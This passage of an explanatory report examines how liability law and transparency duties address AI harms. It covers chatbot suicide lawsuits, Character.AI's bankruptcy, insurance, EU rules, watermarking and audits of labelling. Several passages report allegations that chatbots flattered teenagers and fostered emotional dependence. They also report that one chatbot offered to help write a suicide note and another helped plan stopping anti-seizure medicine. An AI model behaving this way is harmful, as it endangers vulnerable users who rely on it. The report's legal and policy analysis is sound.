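| Training on pirated books | Separable | Developers can buy or license the books |
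| Unpaid use of news articles fetched for an answer | Separable | A company can pay publishers or stop fetching the articles |
| Sexual deepfakes | Separable in closed models, partly in open-weight ones | A generator can refuse these requests and keep its other uses, but people can remove safeguards from a downloaded model |
| Training on copyrighted web text without permission | Partly separable | Opt-outs cost small models little general knowledge, but models trained only on open text have matched older models, not current ones |
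| Memorised lyrics and passages | Partly separable | Removing duplicates and filtering answers reduce copying, but some text may remain inside the model |
| Training on personal data without consent | Largely built in for today's large models | Filters can remove some data, but nobody can ask everyone whose data is on the web |
| Energy and water use | Partly separable | Efficiency cuts the amount per request, but growing use can cancel the saving |
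| Local burdens of data centres | Partly separable | A town can refuse a site, but the company may build it in another town |
| Deception with fake text, voices and pictures | Partly separable | Companies can block some requests, but a convincing voice or picture also has honest uses |
| Harm to vulnerable chatbot users | Partly separable | A chatbot can respond better in a crisis, but it may not recognise one |
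| Learning less or losing skills | Partly separable | A tutoring design prevented most of the harm in one experiment, but users can switch to a chatbot that gives answers |
| Emotional dependence | Partly separable at best | Limits on use may help, but the comfort that attracts people can also keep them coming back |
| Loss of work | Largely built in | Many customers buy the tool because it replaces paid work |

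## Liability: making companies pay for the harm

Liability is meant to prevent harm and compensate the injured. It can do little of either unless injured people have a realistic chance of winning and the company can pay them.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. A claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused them damage. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand described reasonable care as taking a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a filter would cost a chatbot company $2 million a year and remove a 10% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so the company is negligent if it leaves the filter out. If the filter cost $8 million,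 the company could leave it out and owe the victims nothing.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The company would still skip the $8 million filter, since paying victims $5 million a year on average is cheaper, but the victims would get their money. It would probably raise its prices to cover the payments, and some customers would stop buying. Strict liability can therefore reduce how much people use a risky product, as well as influence how carefully companies make it.

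Product liability law covers injuries from defective products. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: a manufacturing defect, where one item differs from its design; a design defect, where every copy is dangerous; and a failure to warn. Companies are strictly liable for manufacturing defects. For design defects, many courts ask whether the company could reasonably have used a safer design, a test similar to Hand's comparison.

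SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the reasons for strict product liability to Roger Traynor, a justice of California's Supreme Court. Traynor wrote that the costs of injuries should be "borne by the manufacturers that put such products on the market". Unlike an injured person, a manufacturer can redesign the product, insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers.

### What a claimant must prove about a chatbot

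The leading American case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app where users chat with AI versions of friends, lovers and fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would be grounds for a legal claim, so Conway did not decide what had caused the death.

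American product liability traditionally covers physical goods, and courts have refused to extend it to ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the information in a book, unlike the book itself, is not a product. Conway made a similar distinction. As Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) explains, Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

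That line is hard to apply to a chatbot. Garcia's list of design defects included the lack of an age check, which clearly has nothing to do with ideas, but also characters programmed with human mannerisms, which they show through what they say. Other trial courts may draw the line elsewhere, since Conway's ruling does not bind them. Two American senators have proposed settling the matter by statute with the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

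The easiest defect to argue is a missing feature that the company could have added cheaply, such as a way to report a disturbing conversation. It is harder to show that a chatbot should have recognised a particular user's distress, because any filter misses some cases and a very cautious one would also turn away a novelist or a nurse. A claimant can compare the chatbot with a rival's, or look for signs that the company knew of the problem. In Garcia's case, one sign involved Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Google allegedly decided in 2021 not to launch the model after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into its text. Conway thought this allegation could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman, a law professor, objects that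 the court could not consider at this stage anything Google did afterwards to correct the problem.

**Causation.** The claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death, although they make exceptions. Causation is also hard to prove because many people who confide in a chatbot were already ill. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million of about 800 million users, and nobody can say that ChatGPT caused the distress in every case.

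Statistics alone may not help the claimant, even if a chatbot does a great deal of harm. Suppose that 100 people in a group of users would have had a psychiatric emergency anyway, and that a defective chatbot raises the number to 150. Each of the 150 can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused their emergency, and a civil court requires more than one in two. If they have no other evidence, all 150 lose, and the company pays nothing for the 50 emergencies its chatbot caused. The chatbot would have to more than double the number of emergencies before any of them could win on statistics alone.

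A chatbot's conversation log does record exactly what the program told the user and when. Few victims of a dangerous drug or a polluted river have evidence this precise.

Death and physical injury plainly count as damage. American courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss or for distress without physical injury, at least in negligence and product liability. Most people who learn less or lose commissions because of AI therefore have no claim, even if they can prove that AI was the cause. Privacy law sometimes helps victims of sexual deepfakes, but the person who made the deepfake is often a teenager with no money to pay damages.

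### The defences of free speech and platform immunity

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred Garcia's whole case. Courts have regularly dismissed claims that a song, film or game led a young person to suicide or murder, and AEI describes the case law supporting the company's argument as a mountain. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce.

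Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", because the companies had not explained why words a language model strings together should count as speech. But according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, she allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive that output, so much of the defence remained available. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says it "misses the mark".

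The critics are probably right that some chatbot output deserves protection. A government that could punish a company whenever its chatbot criticised a president would have a powerful means of censorship, regardless of who or what wrote the words. But that isn't a reason to dismiss every claim. An order to check users' ages or interrupt a conversation about self-harm doesn't prevent a chatbot from discussing politics. Such an order still needs justification, especially when it restricts adults, but a judge can assess the justification without first deciding whether chatbot output counts as speech.

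The other defence is Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It says that a provider of an online service is not the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". A social network can rely on this if one user defames another. A chatbot's maker has a weaker case, because its own software composes the answer, and the law denies immunity to anyone who helped to create the content. Both legislators who wrote Section 230 have said it does not cover generative AI. A company can still argue that its chatbot is only repeating other people's text, but that argument is more plausible for a search summary than for months of intimate conversation.

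Claims about design can avoid Section 230 as well. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents alleged that the filter encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. Snap made the filter itself, so the claim did not depend on anything a user posted.

### The settlement with Character.AI

Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google in January 2026, so no jury decided her case. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms.

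Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's view of products or speech, and other companies cannot tell how much a similar case would cost them.

Character.AI changed its product while the suits were pending. It announced suicide prevention resources on the day Garcia sued. A year later, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The lawsuits were probably one reason, but regulators were also pressing the company, and California had enacted a chatbot law earlier that month. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General sued Character.AI, alleging that the change was incomplete because a new feature called Stories still let minors set up explicit and romantic scenes between bots.

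### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. They later also alleged that the company had relaxed its rules on such conversations in the year before his death. If true, this would be strong evidence of negligence, because OpenAI would have removed a precaution it already had.

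OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts for years before, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had broken the terms of use, which forbid minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and it invoked Section 230. The argument about misuse is weak if OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore the terms. The argument about his earlier illness is more serious, although a claimant need not prove that a chatbot was the only cause.

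On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. Few regulators could have obtained a response that quickly, and it required no new law. But OpenAI chose the remedy itself, and parental controls don't protect teenagers whose parents never turn them on.

Dozens of private suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that one mother blamed ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* described another suit, in which parents alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine keeping her alive. That claim may be easier to prove than one about emotional dependence, because a doctor can testify about what happens when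 a patient stops taking the drug.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. Five were private, including a proposed class action about the collection of children's data. A California court process has combined many of the earlier private suits, so families do not each have to prove the same facts about ChatGPT's design.

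The other eight complaints came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They joined Florida and the Canadian province of British Columbia, which had sued in September. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other consumers that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also say OpenAI designed it to flatter users and imitate emotion so that people would come to depend on it.

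This approach avoids several of the obstacles that families face. Consumer law forbids misleading claims, so a state can usually win without proving that a claim led to a particular death. Nor does the state have to show that ChatGPT is a product. Section 230 does not cover OpenAI's own advertising, and the First Amendment gives false advertising little protection. But OpenAI could satisfy such a law by making more modest claims, without making its chatbot any safer, and the families would not normally receive the penalties.

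OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August. States had recently used similar claims against Meta over children's use of social media. The same article reports that those claims won $942 million, while Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports an $18 billion settlement. Even the lower figure would be large enough to concern a company's managers.

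### Whether liability makes people safer

When a company changes its product after being sued, this suggests that liability works, but the company might have made the change anyway. Researchers have better evidence from medicine, where American states have repeatedly changed the rules for suing doctors.

Most of the evidence on whether malpractice liability improves health care is discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of the link between liability risk and quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. Of 16 studies of obstetric care, nine found no link and seven found limited evidence. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) was more favourable to liability. It found that hospital patient safety generally got worse in five states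 that had capped damages for pain and suffering, compared with states that had not.

Deterrence is weak partly because few injured patients sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) identified 280 patients in New York hospital records who had been injured by negligent treatment. Only eight had filed a malpractice claim. Insurance also pays most of the damages, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on their own record.

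Suing is also expensive and slow. Studdert and colleagues (2006) studied 1,452 medical malpractice claims that insurers had closed. For every dollar paid to patients, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and administration, and claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution. If a chatbot claim took that long, a child harmed at 14 would be 19 when it was resolved, and the company would have replaced the model several times.

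Evidence from outside medicine is mixed too. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) estimated that the reduced liability under American no-fault laws, which limit the right to sue another driver after a car crash, increased traffic deaths by about 6%. But Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, estimated that state laws limiting lawsuits were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, not counting motor accidents. They argue that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people bought more. Other differences between the states could also explain the result, but the study shows that more liability does not automatically mean fewer deaths.

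A chatbot company resembles a manufacturer more than a doctor. It can measure how its product behaves across millions of conversations, one change reaches every user, and it faces all the claims itself. Liability is therefore well suited to deterring it from causing harm. But if only one victim in four successfully sued, the company would pay for a quarter of the harm and have a quarter of the incentive to prevent it. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by four, if it knew the proportion. American courts can add punitive damages to compensation, but generally only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

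Suing suppliers can also reduce innovation in the products that depend on them. Galasso and Luo, in *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?*, studied companies that made plastics for medical implants and suddenly faced a much higher risk of lawsuits. Inventors then patented far fewer new implants. Conway accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component of Character.AI, because it had allegedly contributed technology and infrastructure. If other courts agree, large model developers may police the apps built on their models more closely, or stop supplying small app makers.

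### When the company cannot pay

Liability deters a company only if it has assets to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

Suppose an AI company's product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million. But the company is worth only $1 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It could halve the risk with a precaution that costs $40 million.

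| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the accident | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Society's expected loss | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| The company's expected loss | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The precaution costs $40 million and is worth $50 million to society, so the company ought to take it. But the company skips it because it would save only $5 million by taking it. The company would take the precaution only if the business were worth at least $8 billion, because half a percent of $8 billion is $40 million. A very large company might therefore take a precaution that a startup with an equally dangerous product would skip.

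Character.AI illustrates the problem of suing a company that is short of money. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire its founders, and most of that money went to investors and staff. Much of the company's value had left it by the time Garcia sued.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without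 its legal problems.

Bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits against a company. Character.AI asked the judge to restate that the freeze applies worldwide, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). The company would tell its users about the case through its blog and the app, because it did not consider them creditors. An injured user who misses these notices may also miss the deadline to file a claim. A state can generally continue a suit to enforce its laws, but it can't collect damages or penalties outside the bankruptcy process.

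A buyer called Smirks and Pangs won the app at an auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

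The bids total about $52 million, close to Character.AI's declared debts. But secured lenders and the professionals who run the bankruptcy normally collect first, and people with injury claims share what is left with other unsecured creditors. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, the new owner can run the same app without taking on liability for earlier injuries.

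The assets included users' private conversations, among them chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale of these conversations. The company has since said it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer.

The families who sued early had a great advantage, because Google was a defendant and can pay almost any judgment. Someone injured by a small company with no wealthy partner could collect only what the company's bankruptcy paid out. Liability has even less effect on the anonymous maker of a nudification tool, who can close one website and open another.

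### Compulsory insurance

A legislature can deal with the unpaid part of the harm by requiring companies to insure against it, as most countries require drivers to do. In the example, suppose the law requires $10 billion in cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. The company now takes the precaution, because it pays $90 million in total instead of $100 million. A requirement of only $2 billion would not be enough. The insurer and the company together would face $3 billion of the loss, so the precaution would save them only $15 million, less than the $40 million it costs.

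This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and price it. Anaesthesia in the 1980s is an encouraging precedent. Anaesthetists paid high malpractice premiums, and researchers used insurers' records to find out how patients died. The profession adopted standards that included monitoring patients' oxygen, and some insurers charged less to doctors who followed them. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, later estimated that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from two in 10,000 to about one in 200,000 or 300,000, though better drugs and training also contributed.

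If the insurer can't see how careful a company is, insurance leads to more harm, because the company no longer bears its own losses. Cohen and Dehejia found that car insurance increased traffic deaths in this way. Insurers also have little experience of harm from chatbots, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

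Nuclear power offers a model for covering very large losses. Each American reactor operator must buy $500 million in private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a fund of about $16 billion. In return, the law limits their liability to that amount. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give them a reason to monitor one another's safety, but they might also use it to keep rivals out. Any insurance requirement works partly like a licence, since a company that no insurer will cover can't legally sell its product. The cost would be hardest on the small developers whom EFF wants to protect.

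A lower insurance requirement would be enough for injuries to individual users. A companion chatbot company with $50 million in coverage could compensate many families even after it failed, and an insurer would probably ask about age checks before issuing the policy.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU has removed some of the obstacles that American claimants face. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A manufacturer that controls the software's updates can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale.

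The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proving either one excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules could greatly help someone who has a conversation log but no way of knowing how the model produced it.

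Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. European courts may therefore have to decide, as Conway did, whether a claim is about a chatbot's design or about what it said.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data files. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss. A woman who appears in a fake nude could claim compensation only if she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, such as a diagnosed illness, and could show that a defect in the image generator caused it.

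A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims about discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants with these losses must instead use the general law of each member state, or rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation, which provides a right to compensation.

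The new Product Liability Directive also leaves it largely to national governments to deal with companies that can't pay the damages they owe. It doesn't require AI companies to buy insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, a member state can choose to set up a fund to pay the victims, preferably without public money.

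## Transparency duties: labels, watermarks and published safety plans

A transparency duty is a legal duty to disclose something. It applies earlier than a lawsuit, which can start only after someone has suffered harm and found a company to blame. Some duties cover content, so a company may have to tell people that a video is AI-made or that the adviser they are chatting with is a machine. Others cover the developer, which may have to publish what it trained a model on, how it guards against disasters, or what has gone wrong. Disclosure reduces harm only if somebody reads it and can act on it.

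| Disclosure | Intended reader | What the reader can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that a chatbot is a machine | The user | Trust it less, or ask for a person |
| Visible label on a deepfake | The viewer | Doubt that the event happened |
| Hidden mark in a file | Platforms, journalists and investigators | Add a visible label, or find out which tool made the file |
| Summary of training data | Copyright owners and researchers | Object, sue, or look for illegal material |
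| Safety framework | Regulators and outside experts | Compare what the company does with what it promised |
| Incident report | Public authorities | Investigate, and warn others |

Labels do little about harms that don't depend on deception. Classmates who pass around a fake nude often know it is fake, so a label changes almost nothing for the girl in the picture.

### How software recognises AI-made content

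An AI company can mark a picture by adding signed metadata, which is a note stored in the file alongside the image. Many large companies follow C2PA, an industry standard that camera makers also use. It works roughly like this:

1. The image generator writes a note recording which tool made the picture.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the image.
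3. It signs the note and the fingerprint with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. Other people's software checks the signature with a matching public key. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint still fits, the picture came from that company and nobody has altered it since.

The signature makes the note hard to forge but does not keep it in the file. A screenshot produces a new file without the note, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploading, resizing and changing the file format as other ways to lose it.

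A watermark is harder to lose than signed metadata because it is part of the content. In a picture, it is an invisible pattern across the pixels. OpenAI began adding Google's watermark, SynthID, to its images in May 2026. It kept the signed metadata as well, because metadata carries more information, though it is less likely to survive a screenshot. But Meta has acknowledged that heavy cropping may destroy its watermark, according to the European broadcasters' association EBU.

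A developer can watermark text by hiding a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and normally a random number decides between them. When the text is watermarked, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check how often the word choices match it.

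A watermark is easier to detect after editing in a longer passage, as a simplified example shows. If a passage has 100 places where two words would do equally well, and the model follows the key every time, all 100 agree with the key, whereas about 50 would agree by chance in unmarked text. If an editor replaces half of the marked words, about 75 places still agree (the 50 untouched ones and half of the rest), and unmarked text would score that high less than once in a million tries. If the passage has only ten such places, the same edit leaves seven or eight that agree, and unmarked text scores eight or more about once in 18 tries. Real edits do more damage, because each choice also depends on the words just before it.

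Text watermarks work by steering the choice of words, so they need places where more than one word would make sense. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one sensible continuation, and much computer code leaves similarly little choice. Some critics also say that this steering must make the writing worse. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

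Each company's text detector finds only that company's watermark, so a negative result does not show that a person wrote the text. A positive result can mislead too, because someone who writes an essay and has Claude translate it gets back marked text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also says that its text detector is open only to selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and universities, so a teacher with a suspicious essay may not be able to use it.

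### What the EU, China and California require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, audio, images and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor has taken responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools. Satire and fiction may carry a less intrusive label.

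Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities do most of the enforcement. Poland's was the first to start work, on 28 October, and the EU has not finished its technical standards for marking, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*).

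In the meantime, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice. The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and no single technique meets all four requirements, so the code encourages providers to combine several (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal.

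The duty has already changed products. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped its plan for a text watermark in 2024, after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was extending its marks to text in the EU to comply with the Act. A company that marks its text may lose customers to rivals that do not, and a rule that binds all of them removes much of that risk. Anthropic applied its text watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region.

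But Article 50 doesn't ensure that viewers are told about the hidden mark. The duties on deployers don't cover private users, and Garina explains that they generally don't cover platforms that only host other people's content either. A social network could therefore show a marked video without a label, and nobody would have breached Article 50. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, places some duties on the largest platforms.

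China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, do cover that step. AI services must add a hidden label to the metadata and, for content that could confuse people, a visible one. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If the hidden label is missing, the platform must say that the content may be AI-made when the uploader declares the use of AI, and flag it as suspect when the platform's own checks find signs of AI. Users must declare AI content that they post. They can ask an AI service for a file without a visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

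The Chinese rules apply further along the distribution chain, but they reduce privacy. A record of who received an unlabelled file could help to trace a fraudster or, equally, a satirist. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no information about the user. California's approach is narrower. From January 2027, it will require large platforms to show the origin data they find in files, but users will not have to declare anything.

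### How many labels reach a viewer

A label helps a viewer only if every step before it has worked. Suppose that 80% of AI content comes from generators that mark it, that 70% of the marks survive, that platforms show 50% of those, and that 60% of viewers notice the label. The share of AI content that people recognise through its label is then:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17, or 17%

In this illustrative calculation, the share would rise to only 21% if every generator marked its content, and to 34% if platforms showed every mark that survived. The calculation treats all content alike, but someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that leaves no mark. If only 20% of deceptive pictures were marked to begin with, viewers would recognise about 4% of them.

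Audits have found failures in both watermarking and labelling. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators, asking each for a neutral picture and a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. Only 38% added a machine-readable mark, and 8% put a visible label on the deepfake. Eight of the ten companies running their own models marked their pictures, but most of the apps built on someone else's model did not. Some of those apps used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose software includes a watermark, but their pictures lacked it.

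Platforms have often failed to show users the marks that AI-made content carries when it is uploaded. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms tested kept the signed metadata on an AI-made video. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and only in a description that viewers had to click to see.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger audit in October 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-made pictures and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, the results varied widely:

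| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

These percentages combine the first three steps of the chain, for tools from three large companies. If 60% of viewers noticed the labels, people would recognise about 40% of such content on LinkedIn and 9% on Instagram. Part of the problem, which should be inexpensive to fix, is that companies record that content is AI-generated in different places. Instagram recognised some of Meta's AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. According to IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, those three platforms missed the images because they did not check the metadata field that Meta had used.

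Laws alone have not produced working detectors either. Since 2 August 2026, California has required companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer a public detector. That month, Indicator examined 13 companies and found that seven apparently had no dedicated detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images made by its own generator. The audits all predate 2 December, so they do not fully measure compliance with the EU's duty.

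### What viewers do with a label

AI labels usually make people a little more sceptical, but the effect depends on what researchers measure. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of about 3,900 British adults read a news article about a proposed policy. An AI label made the article seem less accurate and the policy less interesting, but it did not change support for the policy.

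*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about persuasion. Its 1,601 American participants read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to their views or willingness to share the message. The word "expert" may have reassured some participants. Still, an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so labels are a weak defence against machine-written political campaigns.

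Labels on headlines have had more effect on sharing. In an experiment with 2,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an "AI-generated" label made people less willing to share a headline, whether it was true or false. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labeling the headline false.

Labels on AI-made images can also mislead people about which claims to believe. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people who judged news posts with AI-made or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-made images, as intended, but they also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with such images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. For example, a false claim about a recent flood could use a real photograph of an earlier flood,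 which would carry no AI label.

An earlier fact-checking experiment gives an idea of how large this side effect can be. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showed people false headlines and put warnings on some of them. People who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw some warnings were willing to share 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning but 36.2% of those without one. In the illustrative chain above, 72% of AI content reaches viewers without a label, and some viewers will take the missing label as a sign that the content is real.

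Labelling a deepfake may not stop it from influencing viewers, even when they believe the label. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that deepfake videos still influenced people who believed a warning and knew that the video was fake.

Notices on chatbots have a similar limit. Character.AI displayed a reminder above its chats that everything the characters said was made up. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Sewell Setzer, the boy whose mother later sued the company, knew he was talking to a machine but became attached to it anyway. Such notices are more useful to someone who might mistake a chatbot for a bank employee or a nurse.

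Hidden marks may therefore help investigators more than visible labels help the public. A fact-checker who finds OpenAI's watermark in a picture of an explosion has strong evidence that AI generated it, and can warn a newspaper before it prints the picture.

### What developers must publish about themselves

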